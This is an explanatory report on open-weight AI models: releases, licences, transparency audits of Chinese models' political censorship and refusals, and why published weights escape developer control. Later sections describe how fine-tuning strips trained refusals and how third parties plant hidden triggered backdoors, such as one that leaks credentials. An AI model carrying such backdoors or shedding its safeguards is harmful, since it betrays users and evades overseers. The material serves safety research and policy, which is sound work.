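# Open-source AI policy, transparency and safety in different jurisdictions

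## What is released when an AI model is called open

In everyday usage, an open AI model is one that people other than its developer can download, run and change. The download is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another). More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Governments disagree about whether to encourage such releases, restrict them or leave them alone.

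The argument goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, then kept its later language models closed. Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody leaked the files within about a week, and by July Meta was offering Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 was surprisingly capable, and observers have speculated ever since that Beijing would force Chinese companies to stop releasing model weights, but "the open releases have kept coming" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight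 Models?*). In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By February 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The parts of a model

A language model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. This can be written as p = f(x; θ), where x is the text, θ is the weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed plan of which numbers to multiply and add in which order. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are no better than guesses. Training runs f over a very large collection of text, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training, on much less material,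 teach the model to follow some instructions and refuse others.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Most of the weights belong to blocks called experts. The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts to process any one piece of text, so about 104 billion weights take part at each step. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the total file size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about four and a half bits per weight.

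To run a model, a person needs its weights, its architecture and its inference code, the software that carries out the computation. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the word "model" for only these three things. Developers make the model using training data and training code, which includes filters and settings. They may also produce documentation, such as test results and descriptions of the data. A developer can publish or withhold each of these separately, so the OECD treats openness as a spectrum and considers the phrase "open-source AI" imprecise.

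Anyone with the model's function f and weights θ can compute its output p for any input x, but nobody can reliably reconstruct the training text and procedure from the weights.

### What a download allows

Someone using a hosted service sends text in and gets text back. The developer decides which version of the model runs, what the service records, which requests it blocks and when the service closes. With a downloaded model, these decisions pass to whoever runs it. A hospital can process patient records with the model on its own machines. A researcher can examine the intermediate numbers the model computes, and anyone can copy the file and pass it on.

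The largest difference is that the holder can alter the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, at a small fraction of the original cost. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, fine-tuned Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model. Airbnb told two committees of the US House of Representatives that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" by comparison. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the committees' November 2026 report, which contains both examples. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but the altered model stays on their machines and under their rules.

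A downloaded copy of a model's weights also keeps working if the developer withdraws the model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) describes how an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, which cut off every customer at once. If the weights had been public, the order could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

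Most of K3's users will never own the hardware needed to use these freedoms, because a model of its size needs a server full of high-end chips. They rent the model from a company that has such a server and pay by the token, a small piece of text. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For these customers, K3 differs from other hosted services only in that they can change hosts and keep using the same model.

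### From hosted service to fully open

The Open Source Initiative tried to fix the top of the scale in 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition. It carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These freedoms mean little without the materials, so the definition also says what a developer has to supply:

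- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data, in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The last item covers where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale. A developer must describe data it cannot lawfully share, but need not release it. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, give the example of medicine, where requiring the raw data would exclude models trained on patient records.

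People who want openness for the sake of science differ slightly in what they ask developers to release. A companion text, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists "all legally shareable data" among the components, which reads as a stronger demand than the definition's own list of sources. Stanford HAI asks for the data or an account of it that outsiders can audit. The highest tier of the G7's typology, "Open Source AI with Open Data", includes the full training data.

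An ordinary open-weight release meets none of these standards, because it comes without the data information and usually without the full training code. Its licence may also fall short. The Open Source Initiative reserves even the phrase "open source weights" for weights released with both the data information and the full training code. The table lists the kinds of release from least to most open.

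| Release | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers to requests | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Open weights, conditional licence | Weights and the code to run them, with limits on who may use them or for what | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights and the code to run them, for any use | gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
| Open-source AI | Also the training code and a full description of the data | Any model that meets the 2024 definition |
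| Open-source AI with open data | Also the data itself | OLMo (Ai2) |

Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5.5 only as a service, so customers have no file to inspect or modify. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* noted in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only this way. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a widely accepted open-source licence, and the model falls short of the definition only because the company did not release the training data and training code. Kimi K3 falls short because of both its data and its licence. Moonshot's model card gives details of the architecture, including the number of attention heads, but does not describe the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes OLMo's training text and training code along with its weights. The OSPO Alliance's slides give OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM as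 examples of open-source AI and state that Llama, Mixtral and Granite do not comply.

These labels describe individual releases rather than companies. OpenAI appears at two points on the scale. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the company opened the later ones after the first found few users. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, unveiled its latest flagship in November 2026 without the weights.

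### Licences, and the one on Kimi K3

A licence states what the holder of the file may lawfully do with it. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache allow nearly everything as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms, a condition the 2024 definition accepts. Neither kind restricts what the software may be used for, but some AI developers have written licences that do. Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted it anyway as a sign that such clauses are hard to enforce.

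Moonshot AI's K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge for any lawful purpose, with conditions for large businesses. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The previous generation, K2, carried the MIT licence with only a naming requirement for very large products added. K3 adds a condition for companies that sell others access to language models for running or fine-tuning. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from any source over any twelve consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence exempts purely internal use, and its definition of the hosting business excludes finished products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to someone else's host.

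The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A bank can run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot, but Amazon's cloud division has to negotiate. A shortage of computing capacity probably explains the arrangement. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 in mid-July because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own machines, and the licence gives Moonshot a way to claim part of what they earn. Moonshot attached the same two conditions to the weights of the successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026.

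Moonshot calls K3 "open-weight" and not "open source", and Willison gives it credit for that.

### What governments can do about open models

Governments have a fairly short list of instruments, and several of them already use more than one.

- They can exempt open models from duties that closed ones carry. The European Union's AI Act lifts some documentation duties from open-source models.
- They can fund open models. The House committees' report of November 2026 urges the United States to build up its own, so that American firms have an alternative to Chinese ones.
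- They can require openness, most easily where they pay, by making publication a condition of a grant or a public contract.
- They can test models before release, or demand notice so that they have time to. Stanford HAI describes the US administration as already requiring advance notice of new models and as weighing similar scrutiny for Chinese open ones.
- They can license exports. A Chinese draft of 16 October 2026 would restrict sending the weights of the most capable models abroad, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names K3 as a model of the size it has in view. The draft promises easier procedures for open-source exports.
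- They can bar foreign models from their own market, or from government systems.

All but the last of these apply to the developer, at or before publication. A ban on a foreign model has to apply to its users, and its legal basis in the United States is uncertain. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who suggests that the law may treat downloading published weights as an exempt transfer of information. A signed contract with the developer is much easier to restrict. Moonshot requires such contracts from cloud companies, which may make K3 easier to block than a model under a plain MIT licence.

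Which of these instruments makes sense depends on whether openness provides transparency and whether it reduces safety. The OECD counts transparency among the benefits of open weights, because independent experts can examine the model for risks and biases. James Landay of Stanford HAI counters that nobody can see from the weights how a developer built the model or what it trained on, and calls the practice "open distribution". On safety, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible and their safeguards as easier to remove, while the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous. Releasing weights could reduce safety without providing much transparency, because the weights carry the abilities that worry critics, while much of what an outsider would want to know is in the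 data and code that most open-weight releases leave out.

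## What outsiders can learn from published weights

People who call open-weight models transparent usually mean that anyone can examine them. Outsiders can answer only some questions by examining a finished model, so it helps to separate four kinds of transparency. The first covers the model's architecture, its behaviour and the calculations behind that behaviour. The second covers how the developer made the model, including the training text, the people who labelled it, the computing power and the code. The third covers how the developer tested the model and why it released it. The fourth covers who uses the model after release, what they use it for and what goes wrong.

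| What outsiders want to know about | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Behaviour only, through the developer's service | Behaviour, architecture and internal calculations | Same as open-weight |
| How the developer made it | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer discloses | Training code, and the data or a full description of it |
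| How the developer tested it and why it released it | The developer's own account, plus tests run through the service | The developer's own account, plus any test an outsider can run on the file | Same as open-weight, plus a check for test questions in the training data |
| How people use it and what goes wrong | The developer can see this and may report it | Each host sees only its own users | Same as open-weight |

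Publishing a model's weights probably makes it harder to observe how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can count requests and investigate abuse, but nobody has a record of what people do with downloaded copies.

The transparency argument therefore applies mainly to the model itself. It has three premises: outsiders can inspect published weights, inspection finds faults that the developer missed or concealed, and somebody then corrects those faults. All three hold fairly well for ordinary open-source software, where the argument comes from.

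### Whether anyone can read the weights

A programmer can read source code line by line to see what it will do, but weights have no labels, and no single weight means anything a person could recognise. Researchers therefore inspect a model mostly by running it. They feed in text, record the intermediate numbers that each layer produces, change some of them and see how the output changes. Interpretability research, the study of these internal calculations, requires either the weights or a developer willing to run the experiments.

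In a well-known example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied where OpenAI's GPT-2 stores facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. They ran the model on a sentence it completed correctly, then scrambled the numbers representing the landmark's name so that the model got the answer wrong. Next, they restored the original intermediate numbers, one position and one layer at a time, and noted which ones brought back the correct answer. Across about a thousand facts, a band of middle layers mattered most. Changing the weights in those layers could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

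Nobody could have done this through a chat window. It was also less conclusive than it first appeared, because Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers this method identifies are a poor guide to which layers are best to edit. The first premise is therefore true in that outsiders can experiment on the weights as they like, but they can't yet tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

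### What the censorship audits found

Political censorship in Chinese models is probably the best-documented fault that outsiders have found in open-weight models. Users of DeepSeek's R1 noticed that it would not discuss certain subjects in Chinese politics. A hosted chatbot can refuse because the company trained the model to, or because a separate filter screens its answers. Outsiders can tell which by running a downloaded copy. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) reported in *R1dacted* that the censorship persisted when people ran R1 privately, where no filter on DeepSeek's website could affect it.

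They then built a large collection of prompts that R1 censors. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topic from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and the researchers added others from Twitter and Reddit. They discarded any prompt that at least one of three comparison models flagged as harmful, gave the rest to R1, and kept the 10,030 that it censored. R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and refused outright in the other 2.7%.

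The discarding step matters because not every refusal is censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something harmful. The researchers kept the 10,030 prompts because R1 censored them, so that figure doesn't measure how often R1 would censor an ordinary question about China.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) measured how often models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics. The study put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models, asking each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and individually blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32%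 and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons other than political restrictions, such as their training text or their developers' resources. Pan and Xu checked this in two ways. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if training text played a part, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu take this as a sign that companies restrict political answers to comply with Chinese regulation, though they caution that an observational study can't establish the cause.

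*R1dacted* tested models by asking them questions and counting the answers. This method doesn't require weights, and it was also used on GPT-4o, which is closed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes research by outsiders in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also closed, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. *R1dacted* needed the weights for the narrower finding that the censorship is in the file itself, so anyone who downloads R1 gets it too.

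*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and measured how far each model departed from the others. R1 departed from the mostly Western baseline models in all ten categories, but the copy of R1 that Amazon's cloud division hosts did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither copy stood out.

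If the censorship were wholly in the weights, a second host should have reproduced it. Amazon may have added instructions or settings of its own. The studies also differed in method, since one measured stock answers and refusals and the other measured distance from other models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outright refusals were rare through DeepSeek's own API, but that R1's final answers omitted material that appeared in its visible reasoning. A claim that R1 censors is therefore about a particular copy under particular settings. Researchers with the weights can vary those settings to find out which ones matter, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

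All these auditors knew what they were looking for. A behaviour that someone has planted to appear only on a rare cue is much harder to find. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a behaviour.

The missing training data also limits the audits. Pan and Xu could not determine how much of the refusing came from deliberate training and how much from a Chinese internet that had already lost material to decades of censorship. With the data and the training code, researchers could retrain a smaller model without the suspect material and compare the results. James Landay of Stanford HAI notes that the lack of data also prevents outsiders from studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at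 sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

So inspection does find faults, particularly faults in behaviour that somebody already suspects. Much of that work is possible without the weights.

### Who corrects a fault

In open-source software, a person who finds a bug can send the maintainers a corrected line of code, and everyone who updates receives the fix. A model has no such line to correct, so somebody has to train it further, check that the training did not damage anything else, and publish a new file of perhaps a terabyte or more.

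Open weights allow people other than the developer to change a model's behaviour. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. DeepSeek could hardly have done this itself, because Chinese rules require providers to restrict such content. Users who object to how a closed model was trained can only complain to the developer or stop using it.

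But Perplexity's version did not replace the original. Existing copies of R1 stayed as they were, and a person who downloads a model from a public site today may get the original, the corrected version or somebody else's modification. In guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retrained weights may arrive too late for new threats. They advise organisations to keep separate controls that they can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs. They also recommend cryptographic signatures. These confirm that a file is the one the developer published, but they do not detect or correct faults it already had.

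Correcting a model is easier with a hosted service, because the developer changes it once and every customer gets the new version, whether or not they want it. The third premise is the weakest of the three for open weights, because no one can correct every copy of the model, although holders can correct their own.

### Openness and disclosure, measured

The best evidence on the other kinds of transparency is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen companies on what they make public about their main model. This was the third edition, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as the current one in mid-October 2026.

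The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Publishing the weights earns one point. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, and these disputes raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

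Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives thirteen companies an average score of 41. The five whose main model was open-weight averaged about 50 and the eight closed developers about 35. Most of the difference comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta, are the open developers whose models people argue about most, and they averaged 30, below the average for closed developers. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, scored 72.

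Using one topic from the index to represent each kind of transparency reveals a pattern that the totals hide. The table shows the share of indicators that each company satisfied.

| Topic in the index | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information (the model itself) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Data properties (how the developer made it) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
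| Risks (how the developer tested it) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Post-deployment monitoring (what goes wrong) | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

The first three companies publish weights and the other three do not. The open developers do far better on the model itself, as expected, since a model's size and architecture are hard to hide from anyone who has the weights. On data, they gain one indicator out of five, for stating how much data they used. The closed developers are mostly ahead on risks and monitoring. Monitoring includes a way to report vulnerabilities, a policy of not suing researchers who act in good faith, and public reports of misuse. Alibaba and DeepSeek satisfied none of the seven monitoring indicators, so an outsider who finds a fault in their models may not know where to report it.

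Openness itself doesn't explain these low scores. Open developers can't count the users of downloaded copies, but they can still earn points on the index by stating that they lack this information and naming who has it. IBM published its weights and scored 100% on monitoring. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much each company cares about it, and the spread in scores from 14 to 95 under broadly similar commercial conditions supports this conclusion.

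The comparison has several limitations. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and among the five open developers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta wrote their own while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Five developers are also too few for a reliable average. The models assessed were current in spring 2025 and include R1, Llama 4 and Claude 4. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 partly because the marking was stricter, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new.

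Some of the decline was still real. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents late. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it kept releasing weights that year.

Disclosures can also be of little use. Twelve of the thirteen companies published test results on what their models could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well for that reason alone. Outsiders can rerun a test if the weights are published, but they still won't know whether the model had seen it before. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*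 (2026), which covers a later survey from Stanford, also describes training code as rarely shared.

### What the word "open" can hide

Widder, Whittaker and West raised a different objection, about who benefits from calling weights open, in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They agreed that people can examine, reuse and build on the more open systems, but argued that this doesn't spread power over AI very far. Few companies can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to train a large model, and even the software that most people use to build models came largely out of Meta and Google. In their view, a large company can release a model and then benefit in its own products from the improvements and tools that outsiders make. It can also use the good reputation of open-source software to argue against regulation.

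The argument has some force in 2026. The companies that wrote to Washington in July against restricting open-weight models included Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, and Microsoft, which rents out computers to run them. They had a financial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make them wrong. Landay, who sympathised with the letter, says that if "open" only means downloadable, the public has exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another.

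Supporters reply that the comparison should be with a market without open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that dominance by a few closed providers would concentrate power further and help those providers shape regulation in their favour. It adds that anyone can scrutinise an open system, while only employees can see the inner workings of a closed one. Open weights also let new companies sell hosting, adaptation and surrounding software without training a model first.

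I would not call this a complete answer, but the two sides are partly talking about different markets. Open weights create competition among those who run and adapt a model (seven providers offered Kimi K3 on its first day), but much less among those who can train one. Moonshot alone decides what goes into the next Kimi, and its licence lets it negotiate a share of what the larger hosts earn. The practical danger of the "open-source" label is that a legislator may give a model favourable treatment in return for transparency about data and testing that the release does not provide.

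### Getting information without a release

Governments can get transparency without published weights by requiring disclosure, arranging for outside audits or having developers give researchers access to closed models.

Of these, only disclosure can tell outsiders about the training data of a closed model or an ordinary open-weight one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of both to publish a summary of their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies withhold a good deal they could easily disclose. When its researchers first asked companies for reports, in 2024, each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But voluntary cooperation is fragile. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it approached agreed to submit reports in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. A legal duty would address refusals but not vague or untrue answers,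 because readers who don't have the data can't check a summary of it.

In an audit, someone other than the developer is in charge of the testing. Pan and Xu show how much an auditor can do just by questioning a model persistently. Tests for dangerous abilities usually require more, such as access before release or a version of the model without its filters, which the auditor can get only with the developer's consent or a government's backing. Five of the thirteen companies in the index named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may influence what the auditor examines, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

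Research access comes closest to replacing published weights. In its most limited form, it means free credits for the developer's API, which five companies in the index said they offered. Credits let researchers query the model more but don't show them what happens inside it. A developer could also let researchers record and alter the model's intermediate numbers on the developer's machines, which is all that the GPT-2 experiment required. Only Amazon and IBM gave figures on the outsiders they grant any kind of special access, so it is hard to tell how common such access is.

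When researchers study a model on the developer's machines, the developer decides who gets access and what they may publish, and it can change or retire the model before anyone repeats the work. Downloaded weights stay the same, and a student with no connections can study them without asking permission. The disadvantage is that a developer can't withdraw public weights from someone who abuses them, as it can with access on its own machines.

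## Why a released model cannot be controlled afterwards

The case against publishing the weights of very capable models rests on what the developer can no longer do once the file is public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave the classic statement of it. They used "open-source" loosely, for any model whose architecture and weights the public can download, because a licence won't deter somebody who is planning serious harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

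1. Nobody can recall a published file.
2. The safeguards that a host runs do not come with the file, and people who have the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them.
3. The developer cannot see how people use their copies, suspend a user or make anyone install a repair.
4. Some future models will be able to help people do extreme harm, for example by building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

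Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They accepted that openness had done more good than harm until then, and that the models of 2023 were arguably below the most dangerous level. The claims about control apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, and are separate from the question of how much harm a release adds.

### Copies that nobody can recall

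Downloaded copies keep working after a developer withdraws a model, and even a restricted release can become public if the weights leak. After the Llama leak of 2023, Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because model weights were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to pass on without a trace. Kimi K3 is about six times that size, which makes copying slower but doesn't prevent it.

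Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so the argument does not come only from opponents of open weights.

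Old models matter less over time, since most people move on to better ones. But someone who has a model that works for a harmful purpose has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

### Safeguards around the model and inside it

A hosted service's filters, usage limits and account checks run on the host's computers. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in joint guidance published in October 2026 that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights, so whoever runs the model has to supply them. A criminal running a private copy will not follow that guidance. Some developers publish a filter with the model, but it is separate software that a user can leave out.

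The refusals that a developer trains into the weights do come with the file, but a small amount of further training can remove them. This is because the model has already learned dangerous facts along with harmless ones by the time safety training begins, and safety training mostly teaches it not to give certain answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

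Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it. They also report that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, offers thousands of such versions of advanced open-weight models.

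People also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may make it refuse less often, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al.) notes that standard tests often miss the change. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing models can have the same effect without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

A third party can also add harmful behaviour to a model before passing a copy on. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a hidden behaviour in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which leaked a software project's credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting hidden behaviour by changing only about 0.02% of a model's weights. This is why Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to find out where a model file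 came from before testing how it behaves.

### Monitoring, suspension and repair

A provider can close the account of a customer who uses its model to write malware, and search its records for similar cases. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, and Tse and colleagues add that it can't trace an incident back to the person responsible. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. People who run their own copy can also leave out the hidden mark that a provider can add to every image or text its service produces to label it as AI-generated, which makes deepfakes and phishing messages harder to identify.

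Some monitoring remains possible for the largest models, because most people rent them from a host that can keep records, filter requests and ban customers. A banned customer can still try another host. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the computing power and skill to run or fine-tune them privately.

Releasing a corrected version does not change existing copies, as with R1. Seger and colleagues observe that malicious users have a reason to avoid a version that closes a loophole. When many applications are built on the same few models, one flaw can make them all fail in similar ways, and each operator has to fix the flaw separately.

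Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits of openness may still outweigh the additional risk. Whether they do depends partly on whether developers can build a safeguard that keeps working after the weights are published.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If safety training only hides knowledge that a model still has, keeping the model from ever learning it might be a more durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea on biology.

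To search hundreds of millions of documents with little computing power, the researchers first used a program that flagged any document containing two or more words from a list. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 biology documents. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier also reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

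The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

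The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, using up to 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred updates, and often much sooner.

This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get. The biology dataset they used is part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need more dangerous material.

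Filtering also leaves several problems unsolved. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model may add little. Filtering doesn't seem to work against behaviour that requires no specialist knowledge, such as abuse or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. Filtering would probably do little against hacking either, because a model good at ordinary programming already has much of the necessary skill.

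It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, which had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a little discouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology from the training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the model performed about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had its biology data halved in this way. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but it suggests that a developer has to filter thoroughly to gain anything.

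### Safeguards built to resist retraining

Other researchers leave the training text alone and try to make the safeguard itself hard to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to change the internal numbers it produces for harmful text while keeping those for harmless text the same. Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal numbers in ways that tend to produce harmful answers and trains the model to behave properly anyway.

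These methods work fairly well against clever prompts but have mostly failed against fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though nobody had tried to attack it. They did not test another well-known method, tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), partly because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

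Circuit breaking complemented filtering in one respect, by making models resist giving the answer even when it was in the text supplied to them. But no combination of protections worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied it with the relevant text. They also tried training the models on false biology, but this often raised their scores on the test instead of lowering them.

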